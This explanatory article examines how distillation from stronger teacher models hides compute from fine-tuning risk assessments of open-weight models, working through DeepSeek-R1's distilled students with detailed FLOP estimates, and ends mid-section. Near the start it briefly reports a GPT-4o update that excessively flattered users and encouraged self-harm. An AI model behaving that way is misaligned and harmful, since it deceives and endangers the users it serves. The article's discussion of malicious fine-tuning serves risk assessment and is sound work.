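# Distillation from stronger teacher models and the compute it leaves out of a fine-tuning budget

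## What is the compute-ratio test, and what does distillation hide from it?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. Researchers have used the method since the 2010s, mostly to get a smaller, cheaper model that behaves like a large one. It drew much wider attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a family of small models trained on the written reasoning of R1, a far larger model.

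Anyone can train an openly released model further. The compute-ratio test estimates how much this could add by dividing the compute used for the extra training by the compute used for the original training. If the ratio is small, an assessor expects little improvement. Distillation can make this test misleading. The ratio can be tiny even when most of the work behind the result went into the teacher, which another developer paid to train.

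### Counting training compute

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts trillions of tokens, and each error slightly changes the weights. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage that adapts the model to a particular purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. If someone fine-tunes a released model, that model is called the base model, or base, of the new one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the two stages use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect.

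Since the arithmetic is the same, one unit serves for both: the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For most language models a short formula comes close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula fits dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. For models that route each token through only part of the network, the parameter count includes only the parameters active on each token.

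Fine-tuning this 3.8-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the pretraining compute. The parameter count appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so for a given base model the ratio is just fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens, regardless of what the tokens contain.

### Why assessors want a bound

A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights (parameters that anyone may download). People were downloading it from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million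 times a month, and nobody can recall those copies.

An assessor deciding on such a release therefore has to consider models that do not exist yet. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Beijing-based Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want the assessment to cover whatever a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for worst-case assessment under malicious fine-tuning.

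The direct way to estimate the worst case is to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss on dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The model improved, especially in biology, but on average stayed below the company's own o3 model. This is useful evidence, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because it reflects what one team managed with the data and methods of one summer. The weights will remain available, so someone who later develops a better method can use them to produce a more capable model.

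An argument from compute seems to offer the missing cap, one that holds for any recipe. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) think that improvements made after pretraining are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations and match models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. If that is right, a small addition of compute on top of pretraining can produce only a small improvement. But they add that better enhancements may appear over time and raise models of a given pretraining size above what current techniques can achieve.

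### The 15% line

Pistillo and Villalobos derive an explicit limit on how much compute fine-tuning can use and still count as small. They were addressing a gap in US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could stop just under the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. But counting all fine-tuning would have overwhelmed the regulator. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, and fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, sometimes less than 0.01%. So Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which fine-tuning becomes disguised retraining, and put it at the smallest amount of compute that produces a detectable change in general capability.

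The derivation starts from test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the data of the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, a study of how loss falls as models and datasets grow, Pistillo and Villalobos find that loss varies by about 1% (one standard deviation). To be 95% sure that a change is real, they need a fall of about 2%, which leaves the loss at 0.98 of its old value. They then take loss to fall with compute as a power law with an exponent of 0.15. If k is the factor by which compute grows, then

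0.98 = k^(−0.15), so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute. They round this up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The 15% threshold is sensitive to its inputs. Setting the detectable fall at 1% instead of 2% would lower it to about 7%, and an exponent of 0.05 would raise it to about 50%. Other bodies have set different thresholds for their own purposes. The EU's guidance, for example, uses one third of the original compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, 15% is roughly 500 billion tokens, about five hundred times the size of the one-billion-token fine-tune, which is therefore far too small to register.

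Pistillo and Villalobos claim that 15% more compute is enough for a detectable general improvement. The compute-ratio test relies on the converse, that anything well under 15% cannot add much. They did not offer their figure as a safety bound on open weights, and one of their footnotes gives a reason for caution about using it as one. The footnote discusses UL2R, a change of training objective that, according to the research organisation Apollo Research, can drastically improve a model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute.

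The converse also assumes that a FLOP used on fine-tuning data improves a model about as much as a FLOP of ordinary pretraining. The exponent of 0.15 describes pretraining, so applying it to fine-tuning treats the fine-tuning as a few more days of the same run. Even without a teacher, this is only roughly true. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), an early comparison of fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch on the same data, found that fine-tuning was more compute-efficient when data was scarce (not counting the pretraining compute), and less efficient once there was as much data as one would want for training from scratch. Still, the assumption is defensible as a first approximation for ordinary text.

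### What a teacher changes

The two main kinds of distillation train the student on different information from the teacher. Suppose that, halfway through a proof, the teacher gives "hence" a 60% chance of being the next token, "so" a 30% chance, and everything else the remaining 10%. The first kind trains the student to match all of these probabilities. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell a model over the internet seldom provide in full. The second kind trains the student to predict only the token that the teacher wrote, say "hence".

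van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, show how the two are related. The first kind minimises, at every token, a measure of the distance between the teacher's distribution and the student's. Replace the teacher's distribution with certainty about the one token it wrote, and the formula becomes that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training on a teacher's text is thus the same procedure as training on any other text, and anybody who can put questions to the teacher and save the answers can do it. DeepSeek's distilled models are of this kind.

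Both kinds can run on a fixed set of text that the teacher wrote beforehand. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as the method most leading developers converged on that year, often with teachers that were no larger than the student but had more training in one field. The teacher has to be better than the student at the task, but it doesn't have to be larger.

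The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives the same compute for training a student on a billion tokens of R1's reasoning as on a billion tokens of web forum text. Web text is a mixture, most of it irrelevant to any one skill and some of it wrong, and the scaling exponent measures how slowly a model improves as it trains on more of that mixture. With a teacher's text, somebody has chosen the problems, a model already trained to solve them has written out full solutions, and a filter may have removed the failures. The formula counts only the compute used to train the student on the text that remains. If a FLOP spent on such text improves a given skill more than a FLOP of pretraining does, then the 15% line is in the wrong place as a bound, and an assessor can't work out from its derivation how far off it is.

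Test loss is also a weak point because it averages over all kinds of text. A student could become far better at competition mathematics while its loss on general text stayed flat or even rose, so the 2% fall used in the derivation might never appear.

Pistillo and Villalobos treat distillation separately from fine-tuning, as a form of "model reuse", and propose legal thresholds about ten times lower for models made that way. But they get the factor of ten largely by comparing distilled models with their teachers, some of which are around ten times the student's size. This comparison doesn't show how much a given base model can gain from a given amount of distillation, which is what someone assessing an open release wants to know.

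### Two meanings of "ceiling"

People who argue about how far fine-tuning can improve a base model often have different limits in mind. One limit is the best result that any fine-tuning could reach with ideal data, before the work grows so large that it amounts to pretraining again. The model's size, architecture and pretraining data have fixed this limit by the time the model is released. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody has the ideal data.

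The other is what a particular person can achieve at a given cost with the teachers that exist, which depends on the person and the date. Tse and colleagues sort actors into tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights, through skilled developers with a single machine and professional teams able to fine-tune the whole model, up to actors with the resources of a model developer. They add that lower tiers can get the results of higher ones, because once a professional team publishes its modified version, ordinary users can download it for free.

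The limited evidence for the compute-ratio test concerns the second ceiling, which is what people have so far managed to do with small budgets and the data at hand. The test looks like a claim about the first ceiling because it uses only facts about the base model and the size of the later training. Confusing the two does little harm as long as the available data stays much the same, but a new and much stronger teacher can raise the second ceiling without any change to the base model or any more compute spent on the student.

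### Three costs

A comparison is fair only if it is clear whose compute it counts. Student-side compute is used to update the student's weights, and it is usually the only part included in the ratio. Generation compute is what the teacher uses to write the training text or score the student's text, including text that the developer later discards. Teacher training compute is what was used to make the teacher, through pretraining and then reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training updates it according to a reward for the outcome.

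The three can differ enormously in size. Suppose the 3.8-billion-parameter base has a hypothetical teacher with 38 billion parameters, pretrained on the same 3.3 trillion tokens. The teacher generates four billion tokens, and the developer keeps the best billion for training. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token because it needs no backward pass.

| Cost | What it pays for in the example | FLOP | Share of the base's pretraining |
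|---|---|---|---|
| Student-side compute | Training the student on 1 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03% |
| Generation compute | Writing 4 billion tokens with the teacher | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.4% |
| Teacher training compute | Pretraining the teacher, before any RL | 7.5 × 10²³ | 1,000% |

The first two together stay far below 15%, but adding the third brings the total to about ten times the base's own pretraining compute. It isn't obvious that all of the third should count toward one student, since the teacher's developer presumably built the teacher for other reasons and may use it to train many students. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) still favours counting teacher models. The fine-tuner pays for the first, pays for the second only if nobody has already published suitable text, and usually pays for the third only indirectly, through whatever the teacher's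 owner charges for access.

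## What did DeepSeek-R1's distilled models gain, and what did they cost?

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models built on open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series. The one built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B is the most useful for judging the compute-ratio test, because DeepSeek also trained that base model by reinforcement learning without a teacher. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for American high-school students, the distilled model solved 72.6% and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

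Fine-tuning the distilled model took between 0.05% and 0.07% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Including all the compute used to build the teacher raises the figure to about 100%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the teacher's pretraining.

### How DeepSeek made the training data

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1's development, which produced the students' training data as a by-product. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. It ran RL directly on this model, rewarding only correct final answers and adherence to a set format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

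To fix this, DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and legible. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the chat version of the same base model, rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten solutions and then put it through another stage of RL. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of that stage generated the reasoning data for the students.

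For each problem, the checkpoint produced several solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It used fixed rules to check many of the answers, such as numbers in mathematics problems, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with reference solutions. DeepSeek also removed reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 samples.

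About 200,000 more samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. They came from the pipeline DeepSeek had built for V3, and some were copied directly from V3's fine-tuning data. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the non-reasoning answers in that data, and human annotators checked them. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek also prompted V3 to write out its reasoning before answering.

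An earlier checkpoint, rather than the finished R1, wrote the reasoning data for distillation. Guo and colleagues describe the dataset as "800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1", but DeepSeek produced R1 afterwards, by fine-tuning on these same samples and then running a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. The checkpoint scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for the finished R1. The later stages improved the model much more as a general assistant. On ArenaHard, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers to open-ended requests, the checkpoint scored 73.2 and R1 scored 92.3.

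The supplement to the version of the paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, breaks the dataset down by subject. Multiplying samples by average length gives each subject's share of the tokens:

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens per sample | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
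| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The general samples make up more than a fifth of the dataset by number but only 6% by length, so well over 90% of the text the students learned to predict was mathematics and code. Most of that text was long reasoning, with attempts at a solution, checks and sometimes fresh starts.

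DeepSeek trained all six students on this dataset by supervised fine-tuning, for two to three epochs (complete passes through the data). It ran no RL on the students, although Guo and colleagues expected RL to raise their scores substantially. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialised in mathematics, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, rather than from plain base models. AIME 2024 scores ranged from 28.9% for the smallest student (1.5 billion parameters) to 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

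Other groups soon tried the same approach with their own data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these replications, describes several teams that fine-tuned small models on mathematics and coding problems, each paired with at least one validated reasoning trace from R1.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning on the same base

The distilled models' scores alone don't show that the teacher mattered, since Qwen2.5-32B might have become just as good at mathematics with any serious training on hard problems. Guo and colleagues tested this by running large-scale RL on the same base model for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, coding and science problems.

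At each step the model attempted 32 problems, 16 times each, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at one problem with each other. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, without anyone ever showing the model a solution.

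| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B after RL | Qwen2.5-32B after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics, mostly easier) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark. The gap on MATH-500 is small, probably because both models were close to the maximum. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 25.6-point gap amounts to about eight problems, but the distilled model also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench.

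A badly run RL experiment would make distillation look better than it is, but there is some evidence that this RL run was competent by the standards of the time. The RL-trained model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's own reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0 on AIME 2024 and 41.9 on LiveCodeBench.

DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include the original base model, so the size of each gain is less certain than the gap between the RL-trained and distilled models. As a rough reference, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives an AIME 2024 score of 23.3 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family that is more than twice the size and conventionally tuned for chat. That test capped answers at 8,192 tokens, which matters less for a model that doesn't write long reasoning. The RL-trained 32B model scored about twice as high as the 72B model, and the distilled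 32B model scored about three times as high.

The distilled model also came close to its teacher. The checkpoint that generated the reasoning data scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, 95.9 on MATH-500 and 63.5 on LiveCodeBench, so the student was 1 to 6 points behind on these. Their estimated ratings on the programming site Codeforces were nearly equal, at 1,687 for the teacher and 1,691 for the student. The student was further behind on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 62.1 and the teacher scored 70.7. That benchmark depends more on scientific knowledge, and science made up only about 1% of the training tokens.

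The experiment doesn't fully isolate the teacher's contribution, because the two models were trained on different sets of problems as well as by different methods. DeepSeek also reports only one RL run at this size, and a better RL recipe might have narrowed the gap. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of RL in their paper, which they say would take enormous compute on a small model and might still not match distillation.

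DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, for about 10,000 updates. It chose this model because it was released in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have contained such a model's reasoning traces. After RL, it scored 22.3 on AIME 2024. The distilled model of the same size scored 55.5, but the comparison is loose because that model started from a newer base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

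Guo and colleagues call distillation "economical and effective", but write that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Their distilled models learned from solutions that another model had already found, and finding those solutions took a large base model and a long RL run.

These scores date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to today's best models. DeepSeek had moved on to V4 by April 2026, when LMSYS (2026), a group that works on software for running large models, explained how to run it. The comparison is still useful because it holds the base model fixed and DeepSeek published enough numbers for outsiders to work out most of the compute.

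### What the student's training cost

The dataset's size and average length give the number of tokens in one pass:

804,745 samples × 5,355 tokens ≈ 4.31 × 10⁹ tokens

Putting two and three passes into the formula from the previous section gives a range for the student-side compute:

- two passes: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP
- three passes: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

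The base had gone through far more text. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen team pretrained the series on 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32B model comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning therefore took 0.05% to 0.07% as much compute as pretraining the base model. To reach the 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, DeepSeek would have had to fine-tune on 2.7 trillion tokens, at least 200 times as many as it used.

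These figures are about as reliable as outside estimates can be, because DeepSeek reported the sample count, the average length and the range of epochs. Small errors remain because DeepSeek and Qwen models divide text into tokens somewhat differently, and because the formula leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of two, the result would be under 0.15%.

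The RL run on the same base probably used more compute than this. DeepSeek's published costs don't include that run, but the set-up allows a rough estimate. More than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts each make at least 5.1 million attempts. Suppose that they averaged 5,355 tokens, the same length as the distillation samples. Each token costs about 2 operations per parameter to write, 6 to train on, and 2 more because the method also runs the text through a reference copy of the model to limit how far training drifts. This comes to

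10 × (32 × 10⁹) × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 9 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 0.25% of the base's pretraining. The true figure could easily be half or double that, depending on how long the attempts were.

On this estimate, the RL run used three to five times as much compute as the distillation but produced a clearly weaker model. Ranking the two by compute ratio would therefore place the weaker model higher. Both ratios are also so small that either run would count as negligible under the compute-ratio test.

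### What the teacher's text cost

Generation compute has a firm lower bound. The teacher must at least have written the tokens that DeepSeek kept. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, and treating all the text as the work of a model the size of V3, this comes to

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 0.01% of the base's pretraining. But DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and threw away the wrong ones, so the teacher wrote more than this. The *Nature* supplement doesn't give the number of discarded tokens. It does report that creating the dataset took 5,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training.)

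Converting GPU hours into tokens requires a generation speed. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a summary of the company's released software, reports an average of 14,800 output tokens per second per H800 node for its online service. At that speed, 5,000 GPU hours, or 625 hours on an eight-GPU node, would be enough to generate about 33 billion tokens. This would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.07% of the compute used to pretrain the base model. If this estimate is right, the teacher generated nearly eight tokens for every one that DeepSeek kept, which is plausible for hard problems with several attempts each.

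The speed is the weak point of this estimate, because an online service and a batch job that writes very long solutions may run at different rates. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an outside team reached 22,300 output tokens per second on a node of eight H100s, a closely related chip. At that speed, the total would be 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

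Generation compute also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of tokens. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H800's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit. If every GPU had run at its 8-bit peak for all 5,000 hours, which never happens in practice, generation would still have used only about 1% of the compute that went into pretraining the base model.

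DeepSeek made the dataset to train R1 and would have needed it anyway, so reusing it for the distilled models cost almost nothing extra.

### What the teacher cost to train

The teacher's RL comes next. DeepSeek reports 101,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero (512 GPUs for about 198 hours) and 41,000 for R1. R1-Zero belongs in the bill because its solutions, once rewritten, were the starting material for the model that taught the students. Assuming that the GPUs averaged 30% of their 16-bit peak speed,

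142,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 4% of the base's pretraining.

The hours are DeepSeek's own figure, but the 30% is a guess, and probably a high one. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million H800 hours, which works out to about 35% of the same peak speed, and DeepSeek had done a great deal of engineering to make it efficient. RL is usually less efficient because much of the time goes to generating text. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that when a model generates one token after another, the processors mostly wait for data from memory and do much less arithmetic than they could.

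Estimating compute from tokens instead of hours gives a lower number. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues describe responses of hundreds to thousands of tokens, so an average of 10,000 is a generous assumption. Even at that length, with 10 operations per active parameter per token, the total would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The 30% assumption gives 1.1 × 10²³ for the same run, more than five times as much.

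The 41,000 hours for R1 also include the second RL stage, which came after the students' data was created, so it's best to treat 4% as an upper bound on what RL contributed to the teacher.

That leaves the teacher's pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* confirms that V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

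or 95% of what the Qwen team spent on pretraining the student's base.

Two other calculations give similar figures. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more general model of training compute and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The three figures range from 84% to 107% of the compute used to pretrain the student's base model.

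Pretraining the teacher took about as much compute as pretraining the student's base, even though the teacher has about twenty times as many total parameters. The teacher has only slightly more active parameters than the student, and the Qwen team trained the student's base on more text.

### The whole bill

| Cost | FLOP | Share of the base's pretraining | Running total | How firm the figure is |
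|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% | Calculated from reported token counts |
| Writing the data, including discarded text | about 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.07% | 0.12–0.14% | Estimated from reported GPU hours and an assumed speed |
| The teacher's RL | up to 1.5 × 10²³ | 4% | about 4.5% | Upper bound, from reported GPU hours and an assumed 30% of peak speed |
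| The teacher's pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 95% | about 100% | Calculated from reported token and parameter counts |

DeepSeek measured the GPU hours and counted the tokens, but it published none of the FLOP figures in the table. They are all conversions.

Only the teacher's pretraining takes the total past 15%, or past the one-third mark in the EU's guidance. The rows above it in the table add up to about 4.5%, and the uncertainties are too small to bring that to 15%. For the teacher's RL alone to reach 15%, the GPUs would have had to do arithmetic nearly three times as fast as they did during V3's pretraining. Even the lowest of the three pretraining estimates is two and a half times the one-third mark.

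This holds for the 32B student but not for all six models. The student-side ratio hardly changes with the size of the base, but the teacher's costs are the same number of FLOP whatever the student's size, so they are a larger share for a smaller base. At 18 trillion tokens, a 14-billion-parameter base takes about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, which makes the teacher's RL up to 10% of the base's pretraining and the teacher's pretraining more than 200%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter base the RL alone could come to more than 90%, and the teacher's pretraining to about twenty times the base's. (This leaves out the additional mathematics training that the smallest student's base had received.)

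The compute total also leaves out several items, all of which would add to the teacher's side. After pretraining V3-Base, DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU hours to extend the length of text it could handle, compared with 142,000 hours for all of the RL. The company also tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, without much success, and ran preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. Its figures for V3 exclude earlier research and trial runs. The total also omits the training of DeepSeek-V2.5, which wrote some of the general samples.

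V3-Base may also have learned indirectly from other developers' models, whose training costs DeepSeek could not have known. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek didn't deliberately include synthetic text in V3-Base's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages in it contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

The gap between the student's costs and the teacher's is just as wide in dollars. DeepSeek prices an H800 at $2 an hour. At that rate, V3's pretraining cost $5.3 million, the RL for R1-Zero and R1 cost $284,000 in total, and the dataset cost $10,000. Fine-tuning the 32B student would have taken roughly 1,500 to 2,300 GPU hours at 30% of peak speed, which would cost between $3,000 and $5,000.

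## Why is it cheaper to copy a solution than to find one?

DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B probably used several times as much compute as the distillation did, and it still produced the weaker model. The main reason is that a model learns less from each piece of text in RL. It may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. In distillation, the teacher has already found the solution, so the student has a target at every token.

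### One grade per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the reward is simply right or wrong, an attempt can't yield more than one bit, whether it runs to fifty tokens or fifty thousand. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the limit at k bits for k attempts at the same problem, and the model gets that much only if it succeeds half the time. In the earlier GRPO example, where 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the rewards carry

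16 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 13 bits

At 5,355 tokens per attempt, the average length of DeepSeek's distillation samples, the model writes about 86,000 tokens to get those 13 bits.

Harder problems take more compute. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 98% of the time. Every reward is then zero, so every GRPO advantage is also zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. On average, the model has to write a thousand solutions, or more than five million tokens, to get a correct one.

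*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a solution is a path through a tree of choices and the untrained model picks at random. If only a fully correct path earns a reward, the model learns nothing until it samples the whole path. With ten steps and four options at each, each attempt has a one in 4¹⁰ chance of succeeding, or about one in a million. A student that is shown the correct path only has to learn ten separate four-way choices.

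Language models begin RL with some skill. DeepSeek's base model could already solve some AIME problems, so it had successes to reinforce. Even so, *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes RL as spending most of its compute on search, which means trying solutions and working out which deserve credit. This is more an interpretation than a FLOP count, since by the arithmetic used for DeepSeek's run, 6 of every 10 operations go into the training pass. But the model has to write and process every attempt, and most attempts at hard problems fail.

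### One target per token

When a student trains on a teacher's text, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_T)]

Here p(yₜ) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's t-th token after reading the problem and the teacher's text up to that point. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 to the tokens of a three-token solution. With natural logarithms, they add 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss, about 5.4 in total. The third token, where the student would have written something else, accounts for 85% of the loss, and training pushes hardest there. A failed attempt in RL wouldn't have shown where the mistake was.

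According to Thinking Machines Lab, RL teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, while distillation teaches a number that grows with the length of the text. But not all of those bits are useful, because a demonstration mixes the steps that matter with accidents of wording, and the student is trained to reproduce both. Morris and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level word problems with only 13 adjustable parameters. RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 83%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million adjustable parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts far more than that, so a teacher's text keeps its advantage, but counting bits overstates it.

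Another weakness of fixed text is that the student practises only on partial solutions the teacher wrote. When it works alone and makes an early mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a position it never saw in training, and its errors can build up.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score it. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At each position it is

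Σ p_student(v) × [log p_student(v) − log p_teacher(v)]

summed over every possible next token v. It's called "reverse" because the student's probabilities do the weighting. Take the earlier teacher that gives "hence" 60%, "so" 30% and everything else 10%, and suppose the student gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. Treating "everything else" as one token, the loss is

0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.220 + 0 + 0.805 = 0.585

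Training reduces this by moving probability towards "hence", and the loss reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Most implementations save compute by scoring only the token the student wrote. If the student wrote "hence", it gets a bonus of 1.10, the logarithm of 0.6/0.2. It gets nothing for "so" and a penalty of 1.61 for anything else. Over many samples, the average penalty is the same 0.585. The teacher can score a whole attempt in one forward pass, which is much faster than writing a solution token by token, and the attempt doesn't have to be finished.

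In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin each wrong line of thought. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it. An RL reward would have depended only on that final answer.

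### Measuring the saving

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL and on-policy distillation from the same starting point. The student, Qwen3-8B, had already trained on text from larger Qwen3 models and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. That is roughly 1,400 GPU hours per point gained for RL and 93 for distillation. The final scores were closer on GPQA Diamond, at 61.3% for RL and 63.3% for distillation. On-policy distillation also improved pass@64.

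The 1,800 hours don't include the compute used to train the teachers. Qwen's flagship, one of the two teacher models for the smaller ones, had already been trained with RL, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with public tools and counted FLOP for teacher and student separately. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions to 400,000 problems from OpenThoughts-3, a public dataset written by the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B. This took the model to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared two ways of reaching 70%:

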